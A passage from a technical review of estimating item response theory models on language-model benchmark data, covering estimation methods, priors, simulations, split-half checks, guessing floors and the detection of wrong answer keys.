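Only the item parameters are left to estimate, and their number doesn't grow with the number of language models. If φ is correct, the estimates approach the true values, up to rotation, as more language models are added, even if the test is short.

The integral has no simple formula. Bock and Aitkin's 1981 method replaces it with a sum over a grid of ability values and applies the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps until the item parameters settle. The expectation step calculates the probability of each grid point for each language model, given the model's answers and the current item parameters. For example, on a coarse grid of −1, 0 and 1 with prior weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, one correct answer to an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 changes the weights to 0.13, 0.50 and 0.37. The maximisation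 step then treats the language model as 0.13 of a test-taker at −1, 0.50 of one at 0 and 0.37 of one at 1, and refits each item by weighted logistic regression.

With several abilities, the grid needs points along every axis. At 15 points per axis, it has 225 points for two abilities, 11.4 million for six and 577 billion for ten. Each expectation step evaluates every language model's answers at every point. Chen, Li and Zhang repeat the usual advice not to use such grids for more than five abilities.

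Stochastic EM replaces the grid with random draws. Each round draws one plausible ability vector per language model, then refits the items as if those abilities were known. The final estimate averages the item parameters over the later rounds. Chen and Zhang judge stochastic EM about as fast as the closest alternative, stochastic approximation, and easier to use because it needs almost no tuning.

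*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* avoids the large grid by fitting a one-ability 2PL to each of its eight benchmarks separately. It then applies factor analysis to the table of 134 language models by eight abilities. The paper argues that separate calibration loses no information about the items. This is nearly true for long benchmarks, but on a short one, a language model's answers on the other benchmarks would help to estimate its ability. The estimated correlations between abilities approach the true ones only as each benchmark gets longer.

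EM can fail on benchmark data even with a single ability. Qu and colleagues tried mirt, a widely used R package, on six benchmarks, and it did not converge on four of them, including BBH and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. They attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data, such as items that nearly every language model answers the same way.

### Perfect splits and priors

Some items have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose four language models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the two most able solve an item. If the item's difficulty is 0.5, the probability of this pattern of results is 0.26 with a discrimination of 1, 0.77 with a discrimination of 4, and over 0.99 with a discrimination of 20. The probability keeps rising as the discrimination increases, so the estimate grows without bound. The same is true of the estimated intercept of an item that every language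 model solves, and of the estimated ability of a language model that solves every item.

Perfect splits become more common as the number of abilities, d, grows. With two abilities, an item is perfectly split if a straight line separates the language models that solved it from those that didn't. With d abilities, a flat boundary can separate the right answers from the wrong ones for any d + 1 language models, whatever the pattern of answers, barring coincidences such as three models lying on one line. A pool of a dozen language models and ten abilities would leave very few items with finite estimates.

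A prior distribution on the discriminations solves the problem by adding a penalty that increases with their size. The log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so past some point, making the curve steeper increases the penalty more than it improves the fit. In the example, if the difficulty stays at 0.5, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a discrimination of 0.96, while a standard deviation of 3 gives 2.5. The data show only that the item discriminates well, and the size of the estimate depends on the prior. This matters when picking out the "most discriminating" items of a benchmark, because with few language models, many of those items will split the models perfectly or almost perfectly. The limit C in the constrained joint method has a similar effect to the prior.

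### Sampling and variational inference

Once every parameter has a prior, the posterior distribution of the parameters given the answers is proportional to the likelihood times the priors. The summary that takes the least computation is the posterior's highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which amounts to joint maximum likelihood with a penalty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses MAP for the one-ability 2PL.

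Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples from the whole posterior. It generates a long sequence of parameter values, each a random step from the last, in which regions appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The average of the sequence is used as the estimate, and its spread measures the uncertainty. Liao and colleagues preferred MCMC to EM because it was easier to adapt to a design that mixes benchmarks and types of score. They gave discriminations a log-normal prior, which allows only positive values.

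The drawback of sampling is the computation it requires. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which studies what language models know about different cultures, compared maximum likelihood with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard MCMC method. In five-fold cross-validation, maximum likelihood predicted withheld answers as well or slightly better, with far less computation. The paper attributes this result to the sampler's difficulty with so many parameters. A sampler loses its main advantage if it doesn't cover the posterior properly.

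Variational inference turns the same problem into optimisation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, often a separate normal distribution for each parameter, and adjusts the means and variances to maximise

(average log L under the simple distribution) − (its divergence from the priors)

The first term pulls the estimates towards values that fit the answers, and the second pulls them towards the priors. An optimiser can process the answers in small random batches, so the method can handle large matrices. However, separate normal distributions can't represent correlations between errors in different parameters, so they usually make the estimates look more certain than they are. Several benchmark studies, including *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, use variational inference through the Python package py-irt. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, py-irt was clearly less accurate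 than the other methods.

### Neural estimators

A neural network can also produce the parameters. PSN-IRT, from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, has one network for language models and another for items, each with three fully connected layers. The input is only an identifier, with no information about the question's text. The first network outputs a single ability. The second outputs a difficulty b, a discrimination a, a guessing rate c and a ceiling d, which here is a probability and not the number of dimensions. An ordinary response model combines them:

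P(correct) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Training adjusts both networks to minimise the cross-entropy, so the objective is still the joint likelihood.

On answers from 12 language models to 41,871 items, PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of withheld answers correctly. Maximum likelihood, MCMC and two forms of variational inference predicted between 70.7% and 72.1%. The gain likely comes from how the shared layers and the training procedure constrain the estimates. It can't come from a more flexible response model, because all five methods use the same formula. Each item has four parameters and at most 12 answers, and unconstrained estimates do badly with so little data, so the result may not hold for a matrix with hundreds of language models.

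The paper also reports that PSN-IRT produces more stable rankings than maximum likelihood and MCMC. PSN-IRT ranked the 12 language models identically from each half of the test data, while the other two methods reached a rank correlation of 0.97, which means that one of the 66 pairs of models changed places. PSN-IRT needs retraining to handle new items, and replacing the identifiers with representations of the question text lowered its accuracy to 78.1%.

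### The tinyBenchmarks recipe

Maia Polo and colleagues fit the full multidimensional 2PL by variational inference with py-irt. Their priors are

θ ~ N(μ_θ**1**, I/u_θ)

α ~ N(μ_α**1**, I/u_α)

β ~ N(μ_β, 1/u_β)

where **1** is a vector of d ones, I is the identity matrix and each u is a precision, the reciprocal of a variance. The six constants have priors of their own, known as hyperpriors: N(0, 10) for each μ and Gamma(1, 1) for each u. The data therefore help to set the strength of the priors. If most items on a benchmark have similar discriminations, the fit learns a high u_α and pulls an item with a perfect split more firmly towards the rest.

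The point estimates are the means of the fitted normal distributions. These means are usable only because the variational approximation is inexact. The priors treat all d axes alike, so relabelling the axes leaves the exact posterior unchanged, and the exact posterior mean of every ability vector would have d identical entries. The approximation uses a single normal distribution per parameter, which tends to centre on an arbitrary one of the equivalent solutions.

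To choose d, the number of abilities, Maia Polo and colleagues fit the response model with 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and keep the version that best predicts a validation portion of the training data. Fit to the training answers can't be used to choose d, because adding abilities can always improve it. Which d predicts best depends on the available language models and the priors. A real ability that few items measure may not improve prediction enough to be given its own dimension.

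Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure for their 14 detectors of machine-written text. They compared models with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 abilities by five-fold cross-validation and chose five, partly to keep the result interpretable. With 14 detectors, though, 13 abilities and an intercept can reproduce any table of logits. The equation therefore imposes no restriction with 15 abilities, and only the priors prevent the model from fitting noise, so a comparison on so few detectors is partly a test of the priors.

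### Scores between 0 and 1

Some benchmarks award partial credit, such as for a summary's overlap with a reference text. Maia Polo and colleagues convert these scores to 0 or 1 using a threshold c for each component of a benchmark. Scores of at least c become 1, and they choose c so that the number of 1s roughly equals the sum of the original scores. For example, the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 add up to 3, and a threshold of 0.5 gives three 1s. This roughly preserves the overall average but can change the averages of individual language models. With a threshold of 0.5, a language model that always scores 0.5 would average 100% after conversion, and one that always scores 0.4 would average 0%.

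There are two ways to keep the detail in fractional scores. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* puts the fractional score directly into log L in place of y. The result is no longer a true likelihood, but the slope for each cell is still y − p, which averages zero at the true parameters if the expected score equals p. Standard errors need a different formula. The paper applies this method to the probability that a language model assigns to the right option, and combines these data with ordinary right-or-wrong answers from other language models. This assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value, which can fail if, for example, the prompts differ. Liao and colleagues instead assume that the logit of the score is normally distributed around aθ − b. This suits scores strictly between 0 and 1, since the logit of an exact 0 or 1 is infinite.

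*The Masked Advantage* found that right-or-wrong scores gave better predictions than a continuous response model based on option probabilities, perhaps because those probabilities are noisy and poorly calibrated. That finding may not extend to partial credit for summaries or translations. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* kept binary scores because a graded response model adds several thresholds per item, all of which would have to be estimated from the same small pool of language models.

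### Scoring a new language model

With the items fixed, the log-likelihood of a new language model's answers, leaving out a term that doesn't involve θ, is

θ·(Σ yⱼαⱼ) − Σ log(1 + exp(αⱼ·θ − βⱼ))

where the sums run over the items it attempted. This is a logistic regression in which θ holds the coefficients, the discrimination vectors are the predictors and each −βⱼ is a known offset. The function is concave, so there are no false peaks, and the computation is very fast.

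The weighted count of the one-ability 2PL becomes Σ yⱼαⱼ, the sum of the discrimination vectors of the items answered correctly, and the answers enter only there. At the best-fitting θ, that sum equals its expected value:

Σ yⱼαⱼ = Σ pⱼαⱼ

A standard-normal prior on the abilities adds a θ term to the right-hand side. It also keeps the ability estimate finite for a language model that gets every item right or every item wrong.

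An invented test of one ability shows the effect. Its three items have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2 and difficulties of zero, and the prior on ability is standard normal. The last column gives the most probable ability.

| Items answered correctly | Accuracy | Sum of discriminations | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 67% | 1.5 | −0.11 |
| Third only | 33% | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| First and third | 67% | 2.5 | 0.33 |
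| Second and third | 67% | 3.0 | 0.57 |

Three language models with the same accuracy get different abilities, and a model that solves only the third item ranks above one that solves both of the others. But the estimates are very uncertain. Each has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.7, as large as the gap between −0.11 and 0.57, so three items are too few to establish that one language model is more able than another.

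Difficulty does not affect this ranking when the language models all answer the same items. If two items have the same discrimination, solving the hard one and failing the easy one gives the same estimate as the reverse, because the surprising success and the surprising failure cancel out. Under the 2PL, a hard item counts for more than an easy one only if it discriminates better. Difficulty does matter when language models answer different items, because it determines how many successes to expect from each set.

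### Does this change what "capability" means?

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation depends on a theory of capability and that most evaluations leave it unstated. When results are reported as accuracy, capability means average performance on a set of questions. In IRT, it is a hidden quantity, θ, defined by a response model. Two language models with equal accuracy can differ in θ if they fail items with different discriminations, so θ is not just a more precise accuracy score.

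Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on four tasks from each of two benchmarks, in several wordings. Accuracy and ability mostly ranked the language models alike. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and had a lower ability on the sarcasm task. Jo and Wilson attribute this to the harder items in the word-category task. The example therefore concerns differences in difficulty between sets of items, not differences in discrimination within one set. Many people would accept that the same accuracy on harder questions deserves more credit.

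Unequal discriminations are harder to defend because the analyst doesn't choose them. They are estimated from the other language models in the calibration, and an item gets a high weight when success on it correlates with success on the rest of the benchmark. On the one-ability MMLU scale from *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, for example, a correct answer about government would typically raise a language model's estimated ability more than one about abstract algebra, a weighting few evaluators would choose.

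Users of IRT can reply that accuracy also weights items, but equally, as the Rasch model does, and the data may not support equal weights. They can also point to evidence that unequal weights are useful. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) combines IRT with item selection suited to each language model, and reports the effects of the two separately. Expressing results as abilities raised validity, meaning how well a score reflects the capability it is supposed to measure, while item selection reduced variance. Liao and colleagues report, more tentatively, that their ability estimates may agree better with human preferences than average scores do. These results support particular ability scales on particular benchmarks, and a scale built from other items or language models would need its own evidence.

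The dispute largely disappears when the goal is prediction. Maia Polo and colleagues use θ only to estimate ordinary accuracy, and don't present it as the measure of capability. If the language model has answered every item, the estimate equals its actual accuracy. Otherwise, the response model can make the estimate wrong, but the quantity being estimated is still accuracy.

Anyone who ranks language models by ability has to justify the weights. Jo and Wilson don't claim that either theory is correct. They propose an "evaluation card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means and check whether their conclusions hold under other theories. For a one-ability fit, the card could simply report accuracy next to θ and explain any pair of language models that the two measures order differently. A fit with several abilities could give mathematics items large weights on a separate ability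 instead of small weights on a shared one. But a vector of abilities doesn't put language models in order, so an overall ranking would still require someone to decide how much each ability counts.

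## Simulations and stability checks

The theoretical guarantees for the estimates do not give the size of the errors for, say, 100 language models and 2,000 items. The guarantee for joint estimation contains an unknown constant, and the one for marginal estimation applies as the number of language models grows without limit. A simulation can measure these errors because the researcher chooses the true parameters and can compare the estimates with them.

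### How a recovery simulation works

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out the usual steps for a simulation. The researchers first fitted a response model with equal discriminations to the results of language models that grade short answers. They then treated the estimated parameters as true, computed the probability that each grader would be right about each answer, and used those probabilities to randomly generate a new response matrix. Finally, they refitted the response model to the new matrix and compared the new estimates with the parameters used to generate it.

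The estimates and the true values have to be put on a common scale before they are compared. With several abilities, the estimates also have to be rotated, and in a simulation the true discriminations can be used to find the best rotation. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true discriminations, so the simulation shows how accurate the estimates are once someone has found the right axes.

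The measure of accuracy also matters. If every estimated difficulty is twice the true one, the correlation between them is still 1. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference) would detect this error, unless the analyst had already rescaled the estimates to the same spread as the true values.

Good recovery doesn't show that real language models follow the equation, because the simulated ones do so by construction. Real models may guess on multiple-choice questions, for example, but answers simulated from a 2PL contain no guessing, so recovery would look equally good whether or not real models guess. Researchers can build violations into the simulated data, but only the ones they think of. If the simulation uses fitted parameters as the true values and the original fit exaggerated some discriminations, the simulated answers will be more orderly than the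 real ones, and recovery will look too easy.

### Few language models and many items

In the largest simulation study of benchmark data, Jiang and colleagues used item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to simulate response matrices under three common response models. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and the neural PSN-IRT method across 18,000 conditions, looking at rankings of language models, predicted performance and item properties.

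The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could finish, but their rankings and estimates of item properties could be unreliable when there were few language models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. Many benchmark studies have too many items for the classical estimators and too few language models for the scalable ones.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites Jiang and colleagues for the finding that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives 200 test-takers as the usual minimum for a stable 2PL, and had 15. The researchers added a penalty that pulled the discriminations towards 1, which kept them all at or below 1.70. But the optimiser inflated the abilities and difficulties instead. The abilities ranged from −15.9 to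 11.1, and the fit had not converged after two million function evaluations. The ranking of the language models was much less affected, with a rank correlation of 0.986.

Difficulties are easier to estimate when discriminations don't have to be estimated too. Bulut's model of coding agents gives every task the same discrimination. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries, and its ability is the sum of contributions from the language model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. Each simulated leaderboard had 200 or 500 tasks and only 27 or 54 agents, yet the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, and the agents' abilities at 0.99. Separating the contributions to ability was harder. When scaffolds differed little and the pairings mattered a lot, the estimated scaffold contributions correlated at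 only 0.57 with the true ones. Testing more of the possible pairings helped, but adding tasks made little difference.

Bulut also compared the 2PL with the Rasch model on real results from 166 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues. The 2PL fitted better, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. Rankings can therefore be stable even when the analyst knows little about each item's discrimination, at least when every agent attempts hundreds of tasks.

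*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* simulated a one-ability 2PL with normally distributed abilities to measure how quickly errors shrink as data accumulate. With 100 items, the uncertainty in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of language models, once N reached about 100. From that point, halving the uncertainty in the discriminations takes four times as many language models. With 100 language models, the uncertainty in the abilities fell in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of items.

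That rule assumes that the language models answer independently, which is doubtful when many models on a leaderboard are closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated MMLU on 1,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but these include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. The paper's claim that this redundancy is harmless for item parameters seems too optimistic. If all the variants within each combination gave identical answers, the 1,000 models would carry no more information about an item than 50, and the true errors would be about 4.5 times as large as the rule suggests. Real variants differ, so the loss is smaller, but applying the rule to all 1,000 models still overstates the precision.

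Clustered abilities can make an item's discrimination hard to estimate even when the answers are independent. Suppose ten language models have an ability of −1 and ten have an ability of 1. An item with a discrimination of 3 and a difficulty of 0 then has a 0.38 chance of splitting the two groups perfectly, which leaves its discrimination without a finite estimate. If the 20 abilities were spaced evenly through a standard normal distribution, the chance of a perfect split would be about 0.08. Both sets of abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, but the clustered set has no models near the item's difficulty, where their answers would help determine how steep the curve is.

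### Simulations with several abilities

Chen, Li and Zhang tested their constrained joint method on simulated data from the multidimensional 2PL, with three and with ten abilities. Each item depended on a random selection of the abilities, with weights between 0.5 and 2.5. The tests had 100 to 500 items, with 10 or 25 times as many test-takers as items. The errors in the logits and the discriminations fell steadily as the numbers of items and test-takers rose together.

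Cross-validation also usually found the correct number of abilities. It always did so when there were three, and when there were ten it made mistakes only on the 100-item tests, where it chose correctly in 68% of runs with 1,000 test-takers and 86% with 2,500. However, the only alternatives to ten were nine and eleven, so this was easier than the open search a benchmark analyst faces.

With two abilities, Chen, Li and Zhang could also compare their joint method with marginal maximum likelihood. The marginal method recovered the discriminations better in small samples, but the joint method recovered them better in large samples and recovered the probabilities better throughout. With 500 items and 5,000 test-takers, the joint method typically took 80 seconds, while the marginal method took over 2,000.

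As the samples grew, the marginal method's error in estimating the discriminations first fell and then rose again, even when its assumption of normal abilities was correct. Chen, Li and Zhang suspect that the fixed grid of ability values caused the rise. This is plausible, because with hundreds of items a test-taker's answers can narrow an ability to a range smaller than the gap between grid points. The mismatch would be worse on a benchmark with thousands of items.

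Repeating the comparison with skewed abilities gave similar results, which suggests that mild skew matters little in samples of 1,000 or more. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, who are concerned about small groups of language models and distributions that may have several peaks.

Benchmarks have far more items than test-takers, the reverse of these simulated tests. This has little effect on the average error in the logits, because the theoretical bound depends on both numbers in the same way. The bound is almost the same for the 395 language models and roughly 14,000 MMLU questions in tinyBenchmarks as for 4,000 test-takers and 400 items. But it has a large effect on estimates of individual parameters. Each item's discriminations are estimated from 4,000 answers in the latter case but only 395 in tinyBenchmarks, where each language model's ability vector is estimated from about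 14,000. The good recovery of discriminations in these simulations therefore doesn't carry over to benchmarks, although ability vectors should be recovered better there.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used simulated data only to check its software, which gave the same discriminations as an independent package on artificial data with two abilities. This agreement is good evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't show that the 134 language models in the paper's multidimensional fit are enough to estimate the discriminations of 5,055 items. Checking that requires a simulation with the same numbers of language models, items and abilities as the real data.

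### Answer probabilities as a substitute for more language models

New language models are expensive to train, and retesting the same model doesn't add an independent test-taker. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the probability a model assigns to the correct option, where available, to try to get more information from each model.

A probability is never a noisier measurement than a right-or-wrong answer with the same expected value. Let Q be the reported probability and μ its expected value. Since Q lies between 0 and 1, Q² can't exceed Q, so

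Var(Q) = E(Q²) − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The right-hand side is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer.

The simulations started with 100 language models that had right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the uncertainty in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The estimated abilities of the original 100 models improved only modestly, because their own answers stayed the same.

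When the researchers added language models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities, the errors in the item parameters rose at first, because the method gives every observation equal weight. A simple average behaves the same way. If 100 measurements each have a variance of 0.0121, their average has a standard error of 0.011. Adding 100 measurements with a variance of 0.25 raises it to 0.026. Weighting each measurement by its precision would avoid this increase in error.

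The simulation used those two variances at an expected value of 0.5, and the size of the gain depends on them. The smaller one is based on studies of how much a language model's reported probabilities vary when the same query is repeated. But a language model might assign 0.9 to the right option every time when the equation predicts 0.5, and repeating the query would not reveal that error. If real language models often behave like this, probabilities from 50 of them are worth less than the simulation suggests.

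Real data also cast doubt on the assumption of equal expected values. For 22 language models, both probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong MMLU answers from HELM were available. The HELM answers tended to give higher abilities. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since a language model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 gets full credit when its most probable option is taken as its answer. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers this way brought the accuracies much closer to HELM's. Mixing the formats did harm here too, as the typical standard error of an ability, with the item parameters held fixed, was 0.126 from probabilities alone and 0.175 from both sources together.

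### Splitting a real group of language models

In a split-half check, the analyst randomly divides the language models into two groups, fits the response model to each, and tests whether the item parameters agree. This does not require assuming true parameter values.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used results from 192 chat models with about one billion to about a trillion parameters. The researchers collected one response from each model to each prompt in eight safety benchmarks. Five of these measure refusal of harmful requests, and the others cover needless refusals, harm in a health context, and truthfulness. The researchers dropped items without answers and items on which every model got the same score, which left 5,067 of the 5,255 items.

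For each of ten random splits, a one-ability 2PL was fitted to both halves, and the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half were looked up in the second. Without priors, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two of the harmful-request benchmarks. With a log-normal prior on the discriminations and a normal prior on the intercepts, they kept on average 68% and 76%.

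Much of the drop comes from selection. An estimated discrimination is the true value plus an error, so picking the highest estimates favours items with large positive errors. Suppose all 500 items of a benchmark have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 25 items with the highest estimates in the first half would average about 2.03 there. Because the errors in the second half are independent, the same items would average about 1 in that half, which is 49% of their first-half average. If the true discriminations also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top 25 would keep about 70% of their estimated discrimination.

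The losses without priors were larger than in either example, probably because some items separated the language models almost perfectly by chance. Each half had at most 96 models, few enough for this to happen, and such items would rank at the top of the list. Most of them look ordinary in the other half. The priors make these estimates less extreme and leave most others unchanged.

Higher retention in this check shows that the priors reduce exaggeration, but it doesn't prove that they picked better items. A prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would give 100% retention and no information about which items to choose. To find out whether the chosen items are useful, an analyst has to test them on language models that weren't used to choose them.

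A fit to all 192 language models has twice as much data as either half, so its exaggeration should be smaller than in the halves. However, 36 of the 192 are Alibaba's Qwen models, and a random split puts closely related models in both halves, which can make the discriminations look more stable than they are. They might hold up less well in a later generation of language models from other families.

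A fit with several abilities has more weights to estimate from the same answers, so the estimates at the top of its list are likely to be exaggerated even more. Analysts can run the same check on it as long as they compare quantities that don't depend on the rotation, such as each item's overall discrimination and the angles between items.

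## Whether real benchmark data meet the assumptions

Simulated answers fit the multidimensional 2PL because researchers generate them from it, but real benchmark answers may not. Language models guess and share training data, and some answer keys are wrong. Any of these can violate an assumption of the model. The model also assumes that abilities compensate for one another, which may not be true. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists violated assumptions as an open problem in applying psychometric methods to AI, and argues that evaluators should release every individual answer so that others can investigate. Its archive, OpenEval, holds over 10.7 million answers from 444 language models, but some of its datasets cover as few as 11 models.

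Most published checks use a model with a single ability, so a failed check may mean that the assumption being tested is false or that the model needs another ability.

### A floor for guessing

Because the 2PL has no floor, it can predict a success rate below the 25% that blind guessing achieves on a four-option question. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c for each item:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

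The four-parameter model (4PL), which PSN-IRT uses, also allows a ceiling below 1, for items that even very able language models sometimes miss.

If an item has a floor and the analyst leaves it out, the item's estimated discrimination depends on which language models are tested. For an item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the chance of success is 0.26 at θ = −2, 0.63 at θ = 0 and 0.99 at θ = 2, which gives logits of −1.03, 0.51 and 4.29. Under the 2PL, the logit rises at a constant rate, but here it rises by 0.77 per unit of ability in the lower half and 1.89 in the upper half. The item's estimated discrimination would therefore be lower in a calibration on weak models than in one on strong models.

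*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares the one- to four-parameter models on each of its eight benchmarks, with about 170 language models. It uses two criteria that start from the log-likelihood and add a penalty for the number of parameters k:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here n is the number of language models. The table shows the change in each criterion when another response model replaces the 2PL. Lower values are better, so a negative change favours the replacement. The 1PL is the Rasch model, in which all items have equal discrimination.

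| Benchmark | Items | AIC, 1PL | BIC, 1PL | AIC, 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | +1,005 | −632 | +1,132 |
| HarmBench | 296 | +615 | −304 | −60 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | +1,088 | −280 | +450 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | +903 | −1,560 | +1,066 |
| AHB | 676 | +578 | −1,539 | +603 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | +787 | −3,319 | +2,880 |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | +748 | +125 | +183 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +460 | −2,089 | +1,554 |

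The two criteria disagree about equal discriminations on seven benchmarks because the BIC has the larger penalty. With 170 language models, log n is about 5.1, so an extra parameter has to raise log L by more than 1 to lower the AIC and by more than about 2.6 to lower the BIC. The 2PL adds one discrimination per item. The table implies that each discrimination raised log L by an average of 1.3 on TruthfulQA and OR-Bench-Hard, about 2 on HarmBench and 2.9 on Health-ORSC. Of these gains, only the one on Health-ORSC is large enough to lower the BIC. The AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data, while the BIC is meant to select the simplest adequate model, and its penalty per parameter grows with n.

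The paper keeps the 2PL partly because the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimation error would spread out the fitted values even if the true discriminations were equal. The AIC is more relevant for predicting answers, and it favours unequal discriminations on every benchmark.

Adding a floor improved the AIC only on HarmBench, where the paper suggests that a lenient judge may let some unsafe replies pass. The BIC never favoured the 3PL, and neither criterion favoured the 4PL. The 3PL results need some caution, because on AdvBench and OR-Bench-Hard the AIC rose by more than the penalty for the added floors, which means the 3PL fitted worse than the 2PL. That can't happen at the true maximum of the likelihood, since a 3PL with every floor at zero is a 2PL. The default priors on the floors, or an optimiser that stopped early, could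 explain the worse fit.

These benchmarks score free-text replies to prompts, most of them with automatic judges, so there is no one-in-four chance of guessing correctly to detect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fits the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL to accuracy data from 103 open language models on 400 multiple-choice MMLU questions in each of seven languages. The average loss per answer (the negative log-likelihood) was 0.180 for the 1PL, 0.127 for the 2PL and 0.124 for the 3PL. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems without answer options, the losses were 0.426, 0.389 and 0.389, respectively.

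These figures include no penalty for extra parameters, but a rough one can be added. With 103 answers per item, free discriminations raised log L by about 5.5 per MMLU item, which is more than either criterion requires, while a floor raised it by only about 0.3, which is less than either requires. The 2PL therefore seems adequate for these data. But the language models were the highest-ranked ones below 20 billion parameters, and guesses can have made up at most about a fifth of their answers, since random guessing among four options has an average loss of 0.56. Harder questions or weaker language models could still reveal a floor.

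The floor also doesn't have to equal the chance rate, because a tempting wrong option can pull weak language models below 25% on a four-option question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the 4PL to search for wrong answer keys, and fixing the floor at chance harmed the search more than any other change they made to the parameter limits.

Estimated floors can also reflect how easy items are, rather than guessing. Zhou and colleagues, who developed PSN-IRT, found the highest average floors on ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, which are all multiple-choice. But GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice set of graduate-level science questions, had a lower average floor than HumanEval, a set of programming tasks where a blind guess would almost never work. Across their 11 benchmarks, those with higher floors also tended to be easier, with a rank correlation of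 0.85. Only four of their 12 language models were weak, so there was little data to distinguish an easy item from one that is easy to guess.

### More ability should not lower the chance of success

In the 2PL, the probability of a correct answer always rises with ability when discrimination is positive. A wrong answer key reverses this relationship, because more able language models find the right answer and are marked wrong. In one item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat together in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150.

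Land and Bikel looked for such items in the answers of 114 language models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. About 70% of the items ask which of several responses to a prompt is best. The rest come from GPQA Diamond and from multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The search had four steps:

1. Remove 1,822 items on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, or on which all the generative models agreed.
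2. Estimate one ability per language model from the 16,300 items on which success went along with accuracy on the rest of the subset.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and fit two curves to each item, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0. The second curve falls towards zero as ability rises.
4. Flag the item if the falling curve fits better.

This method flagged 874 items. It flagged 0.5% of the items in the three factual benchmarks (32 items) and 5.8% of the items about preferred responses. Factual benchmarks therefore seem to have far fewer wrong answer keys of this kind, though the method can't detect a wrong key that strong language models have learned to reproduce.

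To check the flags, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 each item, with arguments from strong language models for and against the key, and had it classify the key as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items, excluding those it called a matter of taste. It classified 81% of all 874 flagged items as either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

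The 95% figure therefore measures agreement with another language model. If GPT-5.4 shares a mistaken belief with other strong models, their answers will trigger the flag and GPT-5.4 will confirm it. Removing GPT-5.4's answers from the fit barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Land and Bikel also read every item above a higher threshold, except those from GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes accepted a key when both answers were defensible. In the MATH set, every item they reviewed had two options that expressed the same answer.

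They lacked the expertise to judge GPQA, so they assumed that all its answer keys were correct and counted its six flagged items as false alarms. On these items, weak language models seemed to guess, while strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option. If the keys are correct, greater ability lowered the chance of success even though the items had no defect.

Simpler methods found many of the same errors. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest language models missed them gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. Ranking by low discrimination in an ordinary 2PL gave 95% in the top 100 but only 72.5% in the top 200. The main method's precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 language models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven, so it will produce many more false alarms on a benchmark with results from only a few models.

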